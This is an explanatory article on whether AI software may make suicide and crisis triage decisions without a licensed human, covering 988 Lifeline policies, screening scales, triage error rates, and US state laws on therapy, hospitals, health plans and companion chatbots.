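# Can AI Decide Alone in Suicide and Crisis Triage? The Law, the Case for a Licensed Human, and the Evidence

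## What crisis triage decides and where software enters

Crisis triage means deciding how urgently a suicidal or acutely distressed person needs help and whether they get a conversation, an appointment, a same-day assessment or a visit from emergency services. Licensed clinicians make this decision in clinics and emergency departments. On crisis lines, it is made by crisis counsellors, who are trained for the work but may not hold a clinical licence. The national line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres that people reach by phone, text or chat. It has received over 25 million contacts since it opened in July 2022, according to Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* (2026). The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, funds the line, and Vibrant runs it.

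Developers build tools that scan messages and score risk, and people in crisis also turn to chatbots that weren't designed for them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes general-purpose chatbots as the de facto mental health support of millions. Legislators, clinicians and developers therefore have to settle whether an AI system may make the triage decision alone. An AI-only decision is a triage outcome that takes effect without a human having considered that person's case. Such decisions are harder to identify than this definition suggests, because triage is a series of smaller decisions, and software can take over one of them without anyone having chosen to hand it over.

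### One message and five decisions

Marian, a hypothetical 41-year-old, used to be a patient at a community mental health clinic. At ten on a Friday night, she writes to the clinic through its website that she hasn't slept properly for a week and that her sister would be better off without her. She asks for an appointment.

Somebody has to notice that this is more than a request for an appointment, even though Marian hasn't mentioned suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz list a sense of being a burden among the implicit signs of suicidal thinking, which are harder to notice than a plain statement, and a tired receptionist could miss it. Software *detects* when it reads incoming messages and marks those with signs of risk.

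Marian's message then joins thirty others in a queue. If she is getting worse, the order in which staff open them matters a good deal. Software *ranks* when it sorts the queue by estimated risk. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025), however, prohibits member centres from triaging on risk to manage their load, letting untrained staff triage contacts, or making callers press a key before they reach a person.

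The next step is to judge urgency. A nurse phones Marian and asks questions to judge how close she is to acting. Software can *recommend* a rating, such as "moderate", but nothing happens until the nurse accepts or changes it. In the same way, software can recommend a response at the fourth step, where the options for Marian range from an appointment on Tuesday to an ambulance tonight.

The fifth decision, which is easy to overlook, is to end the contact by hanging up, closing the chat or marking the message as resolved. Nobody is watching after that, so ending a contact amounts to a judgment that the person is safe enough to leave for now. As part of this step, 988 Lifeline requires a centre to offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours and to make at least three attempts to reach them. The first follow-up should come within 24 to 72 hours.

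Software *decides* at any of the five points when its output takes effect and no human has considered the case. If Marian had written to a chatbot instead, and it had treated her as merely tired, given her sleep advice and dropped the subject, it would have made nearly all of these decisions in one reply.

### The low rating that nobody reads

What people do with a program's output determines which of the four roles it plays, so the same program can change roles. Suppose the clinic's software scores every message and the on-call nurse opens only those above a threshold. The clinic can truthfully describe this as AI that flags urgent cases for human review, since a nurse decides what to do about each message the software flags. But Marian's message scores just below the threshold, and nobody opens it until Monday. In her case, the software made the decision that she could wait.

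Ranking has the same effect whenever the queue holds more messages than the nurse can get through in a shift. If she gets through twenty and Marian's is twenty-sixth, the ranking has decided that Marian won't be seen that shift. When a clinic has a human review every alert but not every person, no reviewer will see the patients the software fails to flag.

How Marian's priority was set is a separate question from whether the software helps on the whole. It may help, because an unsorted inbox also leaves some messages unread, and order of arrival is a cruder rule than order of estimated risk. Marian might have waited until Monday even without the software.

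A single product can contain several of these points. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of them employees of the company Sword Health, describe a safety layer they built for chatbots. A small classifier reads each message and the earlier conversation, then labels the message safe, self-harm or harm to others. Flagged messages go to a second model, the "pass-gate", which separates current risk from figures of speech and talk about the past. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot a protocol to follow in its reply. Software carries out every step. If the classifier labels a message safe, or the pass-gate does not confirm the risk, the protocol stays off for that message.

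### How people judge the danger

Clinicians rely on structured questions, most often those of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which researchers at Columbia and three other American universities created. The screening version has six questions. In Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, the interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up, and then whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. If the answer to the second question is yes, the interviewer asks whether the person has been thinking about how they might do it, whether they have had some intention of acting, and whether they have both a plan and the intent to carry it out. If it is no, the interviewer skips to the sixth question, on suicidal behaviour.

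The order follows distinctions that matter for triage. Marian may wish she would not wake up but have no thoughts of suicide. She may think of suicide in a general way, which the primary care version of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* defines as thoughts without a method, intent or plan. Intent is the will to act, and she can have it before she has a plan, which is a worked-out idea of how and when.

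Once a patient has answered the screening questions, calculating a risk level takes very little computation. According to its documentation, the R function *cssrs_screener* uses six yes-or-no answers to sort a patient into low, moderate or high risk. This sorting is only part of triage. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* says the answers inform decisions about hospitalisation, counselling and referral, alongside other factors such as how recent the suicidal thoughts are. Hospitals, primary care practices and prisons use their own triage documents to decide how to act on the answers, so the same answers can lead to different responses in different places.

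The answers are also less reliable than a completed checklist suggests. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, and that someone a clinician has labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never voiced. Even experienced clinicians sometimes disagree about when risk emerges. Areias and colleagues had five licensed psychologists, each with more than ten years of clinical experience, mark where risk emerged in simulated conversations. They usually chose the same turn, but when they disagreed, their choices were about two turns apart on average.

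Imminent risk is a separate idea that concerns how soon a person might act. 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide to the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) considers a person at imminent risk if the centre's staff believe, from what they have gathered, that the person's present state has a "close temporal connection" to actions that could lead to suicide. The staff must also believe that without urgent action the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. A stated desire and intent to die, together with the capability to carry it out, can be enough, but the decision rests on the staff's judgement and no score triggers it.

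If Marian had texted 988, the counsellor would have had to ask about suicide even if she hadn't mentioned it. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy*, last revised in June 2024 and due for review in May 2026, requires this in every conversation. Counsellors must ask, in their own words if they wish, whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The policy recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages. If the person answers yes to the first question, the counsellor does a safety assessment, which covers desire, intent, capability and buffers (whatever holds the person back). If they answer yes to the second, the counsellor must find out at once whether an attempt is in progress.

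Most of what follows is collaborative. The counsellor and Marian would work out a safety plan, ideally in writing, that covers her warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals she can turn to, and how to make her surroundings safer. Her willingness to do this is also evidence about how much danger she is in. 988 Lifeline (2024) expects counsellors to bring in 911 or the police only if harm is imminent or under way and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan with the person. Its guide defines emergency intervention as a request for first responders, meaning police, firefighters or an ambulance crew. A mobile crisis team, which brings mental health care to the person, is one of the alternatives counsellors must consider first. If Marian refused, they could still send help without her consent, as a last resort.

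People whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted, some of whom had been suicidal themselves, said such interventions are often fraught, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

### Who does this work

The clinician who sees Marian in a clinic or an emergency department practises under a licence, with a duty of care and enforceable legal limits on when and how to act. The 988 counsellor may have neither a licence nor a degree in the field. 988 Lifeline's safety policy and minimum standards do not require counsellors to be licensed. Under the standards, everyone who answers 988 contacts must pass the required training courses before handling conversations independently. Each centre writes its own curriculum around the network's clinical requirements, and 988 Lifeline has also offered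 a core set of online courses since November 2022. Centres also need accreditation from an outside body, though a new centre in an area that needs one can get a year's grace.

States can require more. Wisconsin was among those that required at least a bachelor's degree when ABC News reviewed state data for a Good Morning America report. At the time, 30% of Wisconsin's 988 call operator positions were vacant. Federal officials mostly advise, and SAMHSA acknowledges in its *Model Definitions for Behavioral Health Emergency, Crisis, and Crisis-Related Services* (2025) that it has no explicit statutory authority to mandate specific standards. Its later *Advisory* on model standards for crisis care workers, which the Rural Health Information Hub dates to February 2026, contains ten standards that states can offer, including standards on credentialing and supervision.

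A licensed clinician may still oversee triage. Slides from Crisis Now (2023) on SAMHSA's earlier national guidelines describe "trained team members" taking the calls and "clinicians overseeing clinical triage". Under the 988 policy, a supervisor must be available for consultation during all hours of operation. The policy defines a supervisor as someone who regularly manages or trains staff and knows the centre's current procedures for imminent risk, with no mention of a licence. Ideally the counsellor gets a supervisor's approval before asking for emergency dispatch, but each centre decides when consultation is compulsory. CrisisCrowd's *Study Report*, on a 2023 survey of crisis counsellors, includes a recommendation to standardise 911 practices nationally.

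After every emergency dispatch a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive approach would have worked. The policy has no matching review for calls where the counsellor decided that nobody needed to come. Supervisors may catch a mistake in those calls through routine monitoring, a complaint, or news of a serious event afterward. So on human-run lines, too, supervisors scrutinize high ratings more than low ones. But unlike with Marian's unread message, a trained person talked with the caller before the low rating took effect.

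Many 988 crisis centres are short of counsellors. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mid-2025 survey answered by 159 of the network's 206 centres. Of the leaders who answered the question on ideal staffing, 71% reported too few counsellors. About three-quarters of centres employed only paid counsellors, and nearly all the rest mixed paid staff with volunteers. The survey does not report how many counsellors hold a licence. Contacts with the lifeline grew from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024. A centre or clinic in this position would understandably want software to take on some of the work.

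Matthews and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which volunteers who worked far fewer hours a week than paid staff were less likely to engage collaboratively with callers at imminent risk and more likely to start an involuntary intervention. Counsellors with more weekly hours did better on both measures, whether or not they were paid. This is a correlation, and the study compared hours and roles rather than licences, but it suggests that regular practice matters apart from formal status.

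### Terms for the errors

Under-triage means assigning a case less urgency than it needs, as happened to Marian's message over the weekend. Over-triage means assigning more, as when police arrive for someone who needed a conversation. Four statistical terms help describe how often a tool makes these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of a group who have the condition or outcome. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases.

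A tool can have high sensitivity and specificity but a poor positive predictive value, because predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. Areias and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 for their safety layer, but psychologists had judged 499 of the study's 662 simulated conversations unsafe, or about 75%. SAMHSA cites survey figures showing that about 5% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2023. In a group like that, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

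Deaths are rarer still. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Most people whom a clinician correctly rates as high-risk will not die by suicide. Whoever sets the threshold for an emergency response also decides how many of these people will receive one.

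## What the laws in force in the United States allow

In the United States, whether software alone may decide how urgent a case like Marian's is depends on the state and on who uses the software. A social worker in Illinois may not let AI detect a client's mental state. A company that offers a companion chatbot in Oregon (a conversational product built to meet social or emotional needs) must make sure the chatbot detects signs of suicidal thinking. The word "triage" does not appear in Illinois's therapy statute, in Colorado's, or in the clinical provisions of California's newest one. A clinic therefore has to work out what it may do with its inbox from rules about therapy, licensed work and chatbots.

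Ordinary licensing law already limits what AI may do. In California, only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on AI in health care concludes that AI may not diagnose or treat patients. But a physician may use AI as a tool, and need not see the patient in person or in real time if remote contact meets the standard of care. These rules leave open whether a program that sorts messages by urgency is making a diagnosis.

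Until recently, few AI bills addressed crises. In *Governing AI in Mental Health* (2025), Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues searched for bills introduced in all fifty states between January 2022 and 19 May 2025. They found 793 and judged 143 relevant to AI in mental health, though only 28 of these mentioned mental health explicitly. Twenty of the 143 had become law, in eleven states. Forty-nine required a human to monitor, approve or take part in an essential part of the service. Only six explicitly required oversight by a licensed mental health professional, and only eight required a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts or threats.

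The team recorded whether a topic appeared in a bill, not how strong the provision was, so some of the 49 bills impose very light duties. The count is also already out of date, because Oregon and Tennessee, two of the twelve states with no relevant bills, have since passed laws on chatbots.

### Therapists and their clinics

Suppose that Marian's clinic is in Illinois and that the person on call is a licensed clinical social worker. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in 2025 as Public Act 104-0054, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. It also lists four things that these professionals may not allow AI to do:

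- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients, whether in speech or in writing
- produce treatment plans or recommendations for therapy that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- "detect emotions or mental states"

The third item lets the clinic's software suggest a response to Marian if the social worker reviews and approves it. The fourth has no such exception (National Law Review, 2026). A program that flags Marian's message for signs of suicidal thinking appears to detect a mental state. If so, the social worker breaks the law by using it, even if she reads every message herself. The Act does not define "mental states", and a vendor might argue that its program only matches words. A rating that software calculates from Marian's answers to a questionnaire would be easier to defend, since she reported her state herself.

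It is less clear whether the Act allows software to rank messages. If the software ranks Marian's message twenty-sixth and the social worker gets through only twenty, the result could be called an independent therapeutic decision, a term the Act also leaves undefined. The clinic could reply that it was using the software to manage its schedule, which the Act permits as administrative support.

The ban on detection hinders the supervision of trainees. Kentucky legislators considered the same four prohibitions in House Bill 455, which a House committee approved unanimously in February 2026. Eric Russ, director of the Kentucky Psychological Association, generally supported the bill but told the Kentucky Lantern (2026) that it would rule out programs that transcribe a trainee's therapy session and alert the supervisor to mentions of suicide or violence. He said that clinicians review what these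 programs produce and that the alerts help supervisors know where to look. The bill does not seem to have become law. Kentucky is missing from Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), a mid-year list of new statutes, and from the National Law Review's comparison in the autumn.

The Illinois Act's definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, advanced practice psychiatric nurses and others, but excludes physicians, so the four prohibitions do not bind psychiatrists. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

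Nevada restricts therapists' use of AI more than Illinois does. Governor Joe Lombardo signed Assembly Bill 406 on 5 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). According to the National Law Review, the law generally bars psychotherapists from using AI for anything beyond administrative tasks. On that reading, a therapist in Nevada could not use software to suggest an urgency rating for Marian, even if the therapist checked every suggestion. Gigafact's *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (2025) explains that public schools also may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. The maximum civil penalty is $15,000.

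Colorado and Maine rely on review instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, forbids therapists to let AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without their review and approval. It does not ban detecting emotions. Software may also collect intake questionnaires and mood ratings, as long as the therapist "maintains responsibility for reviewing any outputs". A low score is also an output, so if the clinic's software scores Marian's message below the threshold and no one opens it, the therapist who relied on that threshold has not met that responsibility. She would probably argue that an inbox for appointment requests is not yet psychotherapy, or that being responsible for review does not mean looking at every score.

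Colorado also requires the therapist to take part in real time whenever AI holds a therapeutic conversation with a client. Reading the transcript afterwards does not count. But the Act exempts many wellness tools, including crisis resource directories and safety planning, if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A therapist in Colorado may therefore recommend an app for the safety planning that a 988 counsellor would do with the caller, and the Act does not require anyone to check whether the client finishes it.

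A therapist who breaks the Colorado rules violates the article under which the state licenses her, so her licensing board can act against her. The Act refers to consumer protection law for faults by the software's developer or deployer.

Maine's governor signed Legislative Document 2082 on 13 April 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's record of *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review groups it with Colorado's law because both allow AI recommendations that a clinician has reviewed and approved. Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice under the Maine law, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. A supporter of the original bill testified to the Maine Legislature that it was workable because it placed AI within the existing system of professional accountability, where each licensing board could tell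 its members which uses of AI were allowed.

Other states have adopted parts of these models. From 1 January 2027, Rhode Island will bar therapists, with limited exceptions, from using AI to determine therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans. Vermont has barred AI from independently delivering mental health services since 17 June 2026. Tennessee's much narrower law, in effect since 1 July, prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

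These statutes protect people who are receiving therapy, or something a court would call therapy. Marian is a former patient who has asked for an appointment. A lawyer for the clinic could argue that she is not yet a client again and that nobody has begun to diagnose or treat her, even though the software is already making the first decision about her safety.

### Hospitals and medical clinics in California

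California's Assembly Bill 1979 comes closer to covering triage because it applies to medical care in general and mentions timing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the final wording, which covers any "clinical decision support system", meaning AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to aid decisions about "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment". Crisis triage is largely a decision about timing, so a program that scores messages for urgency fits the definition.

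Hospitals, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices then have two duties. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever such a system informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, if assessing Marian is a licensed professional's job, an unlicensed assistant could not phone her, read out questions from a screen and act on the software's result.

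The first duty is weaker than the one legislators started with. An earlier *Legislative Analysis* by the Medical Board of California records that the April version of the bill prohibited basing clinical decisions "solely" on the output of such a system. That version also required a professional to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". They later dropped the "solely" rule and the reference to reviewing and approving, and changed the duty to ensure a result into a duty to take reasonable steps.

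The California Hospital Association had lobbied for changes to the bill. In its *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert*, it objected that the bill would make an institution legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do or fail to do. It also argued that hospitals use decision support software to find and sort shared patient records, and would have to prove that clinicians weren't relying solely on it. The complaint about records is fair. A physician who reads only the first page of search results has, in a sense, let software decide what she doesn't see, and few people would want a hospital to document every such case. But the "solely" rule was also the part of the bill that would have applied most clearly to Marian's unread message, because when nobody opens a message because its score is low, the decision to let the sender wait rests solely on that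 score.

Under the enacted wording, the clinic can say the nurse was free to open any message in the inbox and so retained the ability to judge. Marian's lawyer would answer that nobody can exercise judgment about a message they have no reason to open, and that reasonable steps would include sampling the low-scored messages or reading all of them by the end of the shift. Both readings are plausible. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Act leaves the final call to the clinician, but the Act's wording doesn't guarantee that. Newsom also vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected health workers from retaliation for relying on such software or declining to rely on it.

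The second duty is not limited to "reasonable steps", so more depends on which parts of triage require a licence. Talking to Marian, judging how close she is to acting and choosing between a hospital and an appointment look like diagnosis and treatment planning. If a hospital's chatbot did all this and ended the conversation, it would probably be performing a licensed function independently. It is less clear whether sorting an inbox requires a licence. If a receptionist may lawfully decide which message the nurse sees first, software may too, because the ban covers only work that the law reserves for licensed people.

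The exemptions raise a similar problem. The Act does not apply to documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders or help with finding information. The definition of decision support also excludes appointment management, to the extent that the software can do it alone without doing work that requires a licence. A booking system that offers Marian the next free slot is exempt. If it offers her Tuesday because it has rated her less urgent than someone else, it is making a triage decision, and the clinic would struggle to defend that as booking. Another exemption lets trainees use AI in supervised study or training.

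Many therapists are outside the Act. According to the Medical Board of California's summary of the definitions, a clinic is an outpatient facility that provides medical, surgical, dental, optometric or podiatric care, a health facility admits people for at least 24 hours, and a group practice has two or more physicians. The Act covers a hospital's emergency department but does not seem to cover a psychologist in solo practice or a partnership of social workers. SB 903 was meant to cover them and would have required licensed professionals to approve AI triage in psychotherapy, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979.

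Professional boards enforce the Act. The Medical Board of California and its osteopathic counterpart have jurisdiction over physicians who violate it, and a board can seek an injunction where the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The Act sets no fine of its own for breaching these duties. From the same date, another new law, SB 503, requires developers and users of decision support systems to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce biased effects. Developers must also give hospitals documentation on how the system performs. SB 503 could matter for triage, where a tool may miss more cases in one group of patients than in another.

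### Crisis lines

These statutes are hard to apply to a 988 centre because their duties depend on licences and therapy, and many crisis counsellors may be unlicensed. Illinois defines therapy as covering any service "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which is broad enough to cover a crisis call. But if crisis calls were therapy, only licensed professionals could answer them, and a centre with unlicensed human counsellors would break the law even without using AI. Legislators probably didn't intend that, so the more sensible reading is that ordinary crisis counselling isn't therapy under the Act. On that reading, the Act doesn't restrict the use of AI software for crisis counselling either.

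The Illinois Act also exempts peer support, so it would not stop a service staffed by human peers from using AI to decide whose call to take first. The Act defines peer support as encouragement and guidance from individuals with lived experience, without clinical intervention. A chatbot has no lived experience, so it could not qualify as a peer. Shumate and colleagues warn more generally that laws aimed at licensed clinicians leave AI under-regulated among life coaches, peer support groups and self-help platforms, while adding to the burdens on the people most likely to use it responsibly.

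California's AB 1979 would cover a crisis line if a hospital or medical clinic ran it. Even then, its ban on software working independently would apply only to work that requires a licence. If the state lets a trained volunteer assess a caller, the ban does not stop software from doing it.

The 988 network's own rules constrain its centres more directly. They ban triaging by risk to manage load and make no exception for software. The ban is a condition of membership, so it does not bind a private helpline that has not joined the network.

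### Health plans

An insurer can decide whether to pay for the hospital stay or the sessions that a clinician recommends for Marian, though it doesn't triage her. Alabama, California, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska have passed laws that prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement, according to the National Law Review. The Colorado and Georgia laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Two bills before Congress would set similar rules for group health plans and Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal insurance programme for older people.

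Under these laws, the human may review different cases than in a triage queue. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) let software help with approvals, including fast ones. But before a plan could deny or delay coverage on grounds of medical necessity, a competent licensed clinician had to review the case independently and approve the decision. The clinician would therefore see the people the software was about to turn away, whereas the nurse at Marian's clinic sees those it has moved forward, while people with low scores wait unseen.

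A triage law modeled on the insurance laws would require a clinician to look at any case before a low score could delay it. This would add considerable work, since most messages to a clinic probably get low scores, and a nurse who had to read them all would gain little from the software beyond a better order in which to read them. Insurers also have records, a formal decision and usually some time, while a clinic at ten on a Friday night may have none of these. Still, the insurance laws show that legislators can base a rule on the harmful outcome without defining therapy.

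Colorado will also prohibit health plans from paying for psychotherapy that AI provides. This affects the market for AI therapy, but not free chatbots.

### Companies that offer chatbots to the public

If Marian writes to a chatbot instead of the clinic, two kinds of law may apply. The first restricts what the product may be or claim to be. Nevada's statute, quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, forbids companies from making AI available if it is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people use for comfort, because its developer did not program it specifically for care. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional.

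Colorado's enacted provisions for companies restrict what they may claim about their AI systems, which is more lenient than the ban on AI therapy chatbots that Becker's Behavioral Health describes. A company may not present its system as providing psychotherapy, as equivalent to a licensed therapist, or as offering a therapist's confidentiality. Nebraska's LB 525, enacted on 14 April 2026, similarly requires conversational AI to disclose that it is not human and bars it from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI.

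The second kind of law effectively requires triage and generally leaves it to software. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson explains that nearly a dozen states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm content and to connect the user with a crisis service such as 988. These laws include California's SB 243, New York's law and Oregon's SB 1546. When Shumate and colleagues examined SB 243 and a New York bill, AB 6767, in May 2025, both required a plan for responding when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and SB 243 also required annual reporting.

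The Oregon law has four main parts, according to Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that campaigned for it. A platform must detect language that indicates suicidal thoughts or self-harm, connect the user at once to 988 or an equivalent, give minors extra protection, and report data on referrals to the Oregon Health Authority. No clinician has to look at the conversation before the software decides whether to refer the user, though the user may reach a human counsellor after the referral.

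Of Marian's five decisions, software therefore has to handle detection, and the law largely fixes the response. This is easier to justify than letting software send an ambulance, because an unnecessary referral does the user little harm. A missed case is more serious. Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had been wondering about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. If this had been a real user, the operator would have made no referral and had none to report. A count of referrals therefore can't show how many people should have received one.

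The detection standard is vague as well. Several states require "evidence-based methods", and Connecticut will require operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" in their response. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting self-harm or suicide outside strict clinical settings. None of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation, so a chatbot may show the 988 number and keep talking. Hanson recommends that policymakers consider hybrid systems in which human reviewers check cases the AI may miss.

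Privacy law, by contrast, can limit risk detection. To detect risk, a company has to infer a user's mental state from what they write, and Washington's My Health My Data Act restricts the processing of such inferences. Keeping long conversations to detect gradual decline also means storing what many users would least want anyone to see.

State attorneys general usually enforce the chatbot laws, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let private individuals sue, so users and families there can go to court without depending on a licensing board. AB 1979 adds only a privacy duty for companies in this market. A business that offers a "health care chatbot" so that consumers can manage their health information or a medical condition must protect medical information as a health care provider would, but the Act does not regulate how the chatbot handles a crisis.

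### The federal order against state AI rules

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and opposed "cumbersome regulation", the National Law Review reports. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state statute. Overriding a state statute requires an act of Congress or a valid agency rule made under powers Congress has granted. A therapist in Illinois therefore can't defend an AI-only decision by pointing to the order.

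Tennessee, Maine, Colorado, Vermont, Rhode Island and California all passed the 2026 laws described above after Trump had signed the order. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the new therapy laws rely largely on the states' authority to license mental health professionals. Because that authority is old, these laws are probably harder to displace than the chatbot laws, which regulate products that companies offer nationwide. The bills in Congress on AI and health plans would add a federal requirement for clinicians without removing the states' own requirements.

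### The position by type of user

| Who uses the AI | May it make the triage decision alone? | Main uncertainty | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed therapist | Generally no in Illinois, Nevada, Colorado and Maine, if the decision counts as therapy. Colorado and Maine allow reviewed recommendations; Illinois does too, but bars detection of mental states. | Whether sorting messages from people who aren't yet clients is therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation in Illinois; up to $15,000 in Nevada; licensing rules in Colorado |
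| Hospital or medical clinic in California, from 1 January 2027 | No, where the task requires a licence | Ranked queues and low scores that nobody reads | Professional boards; injunctions for unlicensed practice |
| Crisis line | Therapy laws often don't settle it. The 988 network prohibits triage on risk to manage load. | Whether crisis counselling is therapy, licensed work or exempt peer support | Depends on the state and on network membership |
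| Health plan | No for clinical coverage decisions in at least seven states, two of them from January 2027 | How much review a clinician must give | Varies by state |
| Company with a companion chatbot | Generally yes for detection and referral, which nearly a dozen states require | What counts as an expression of suicidal thoughts | Attorneys general; private lawsuits in four states |

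## California's vetoed bill to require clinician approval of AI triage

Under the therapy laws now in force, a lot depends on whether Marian counts as a client when she writes to the clinic on Friday night. California's Senate Bill 903 would have made that matter much less. Unlike the Illinois and Colorado statutes, the bill named and defined triage, and it required a licensed professional to review and approve any triage performed by AI. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2026, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, though only one legislator had voted against it on the floor of either house.

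### What the bill counted as triage

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), defines "triage or screening" as assessing a person's health concerns and symptoms to determine "the urgency, clinical nature, or appropriate level" of their need for psychotherapy services. The bill defines "psychotherapy services" as any service that diagnoses or treats a mental health or substance use disorder, which would include a same-day psychiatric assessment as well as a course of talking therapy. The person being assessed need not be a client yet, so a program that scores Marian's message for urgency fits the definition.

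The bill less clearly covered decisions about emergency services. Police officers and ambulance crews don't diagnose or treat mental disorders, so a crisis line could argue that software choosing between a conversation and sending emergency responders isn't determining anyone's need for psychotherapy. The bill also exempted peer support.

Anyone who provided psychotherapy services or conducted triage would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval before letting AI do any of five things:

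- make therapeutic decisions
- communicate with patients in order to diagnose or treat them
- generate therapeutic recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- perform triage or screening

The bill waived clinician approval for the second item if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved the tool for that use and the tool complied with federal health privacy law.

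Padilla's bill has the same title as the Illinois Act, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, but differs in two relevant ways. It would have let clinicians use software that detects mental states if they checked the result, an exception the Illinois ban lacks. Its five restrictions would also have applied to any "individual, corporation, or entity", including a clinic's owners who held no licence themselves.

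The bill's list of "licensed professionals" has eighteen categories. It includes supervised psychology trainees and social work interns, who don't yet have a licence, but excludes physicians who do little psychiatry and most registered nurses. The nurse on call at Marian's clinic could have approved a rating only if she had advanced psychiatric qualifications. An emergency physician could not have approved the software's rating of a suicidal patient, although a supervised psychology trainee in the same department could have.

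### A questionnaire with one worrying answer

Suppose the clinic is in California, SB 903 is law, and software answers Marian's message by sending her the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. It has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. The ninth asks how often the person has been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Marian ticks "several days", which scores 1. Her total is 8 out of 27, which usually counts as mild depression.

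| What the software does next | Approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collects her answers and adds them up | No | Exception for standard questionnaires |
| Sends the answers and the total to a clinician | No | Same exception |
| Moves her up the queue because of the ninth answer | Yes | Uses an answer to judge urgency |
| Offers her the next free appointment | No | Exception for scheduling |
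| Offers her Tuesday because 8 is a low score | Yes | This is triage, even inside a booking system |
| Advises her to talk to a licensed professional | Probably not | Exception for advice, if her tick counts as expressing a serious concern |
| Asks how she is coping and suggests strategies | Yes, unless federally cleared | Therapeutic communication |
| Marks her as low-risk and closes the request | Yes | Decides that she needs nothing more |

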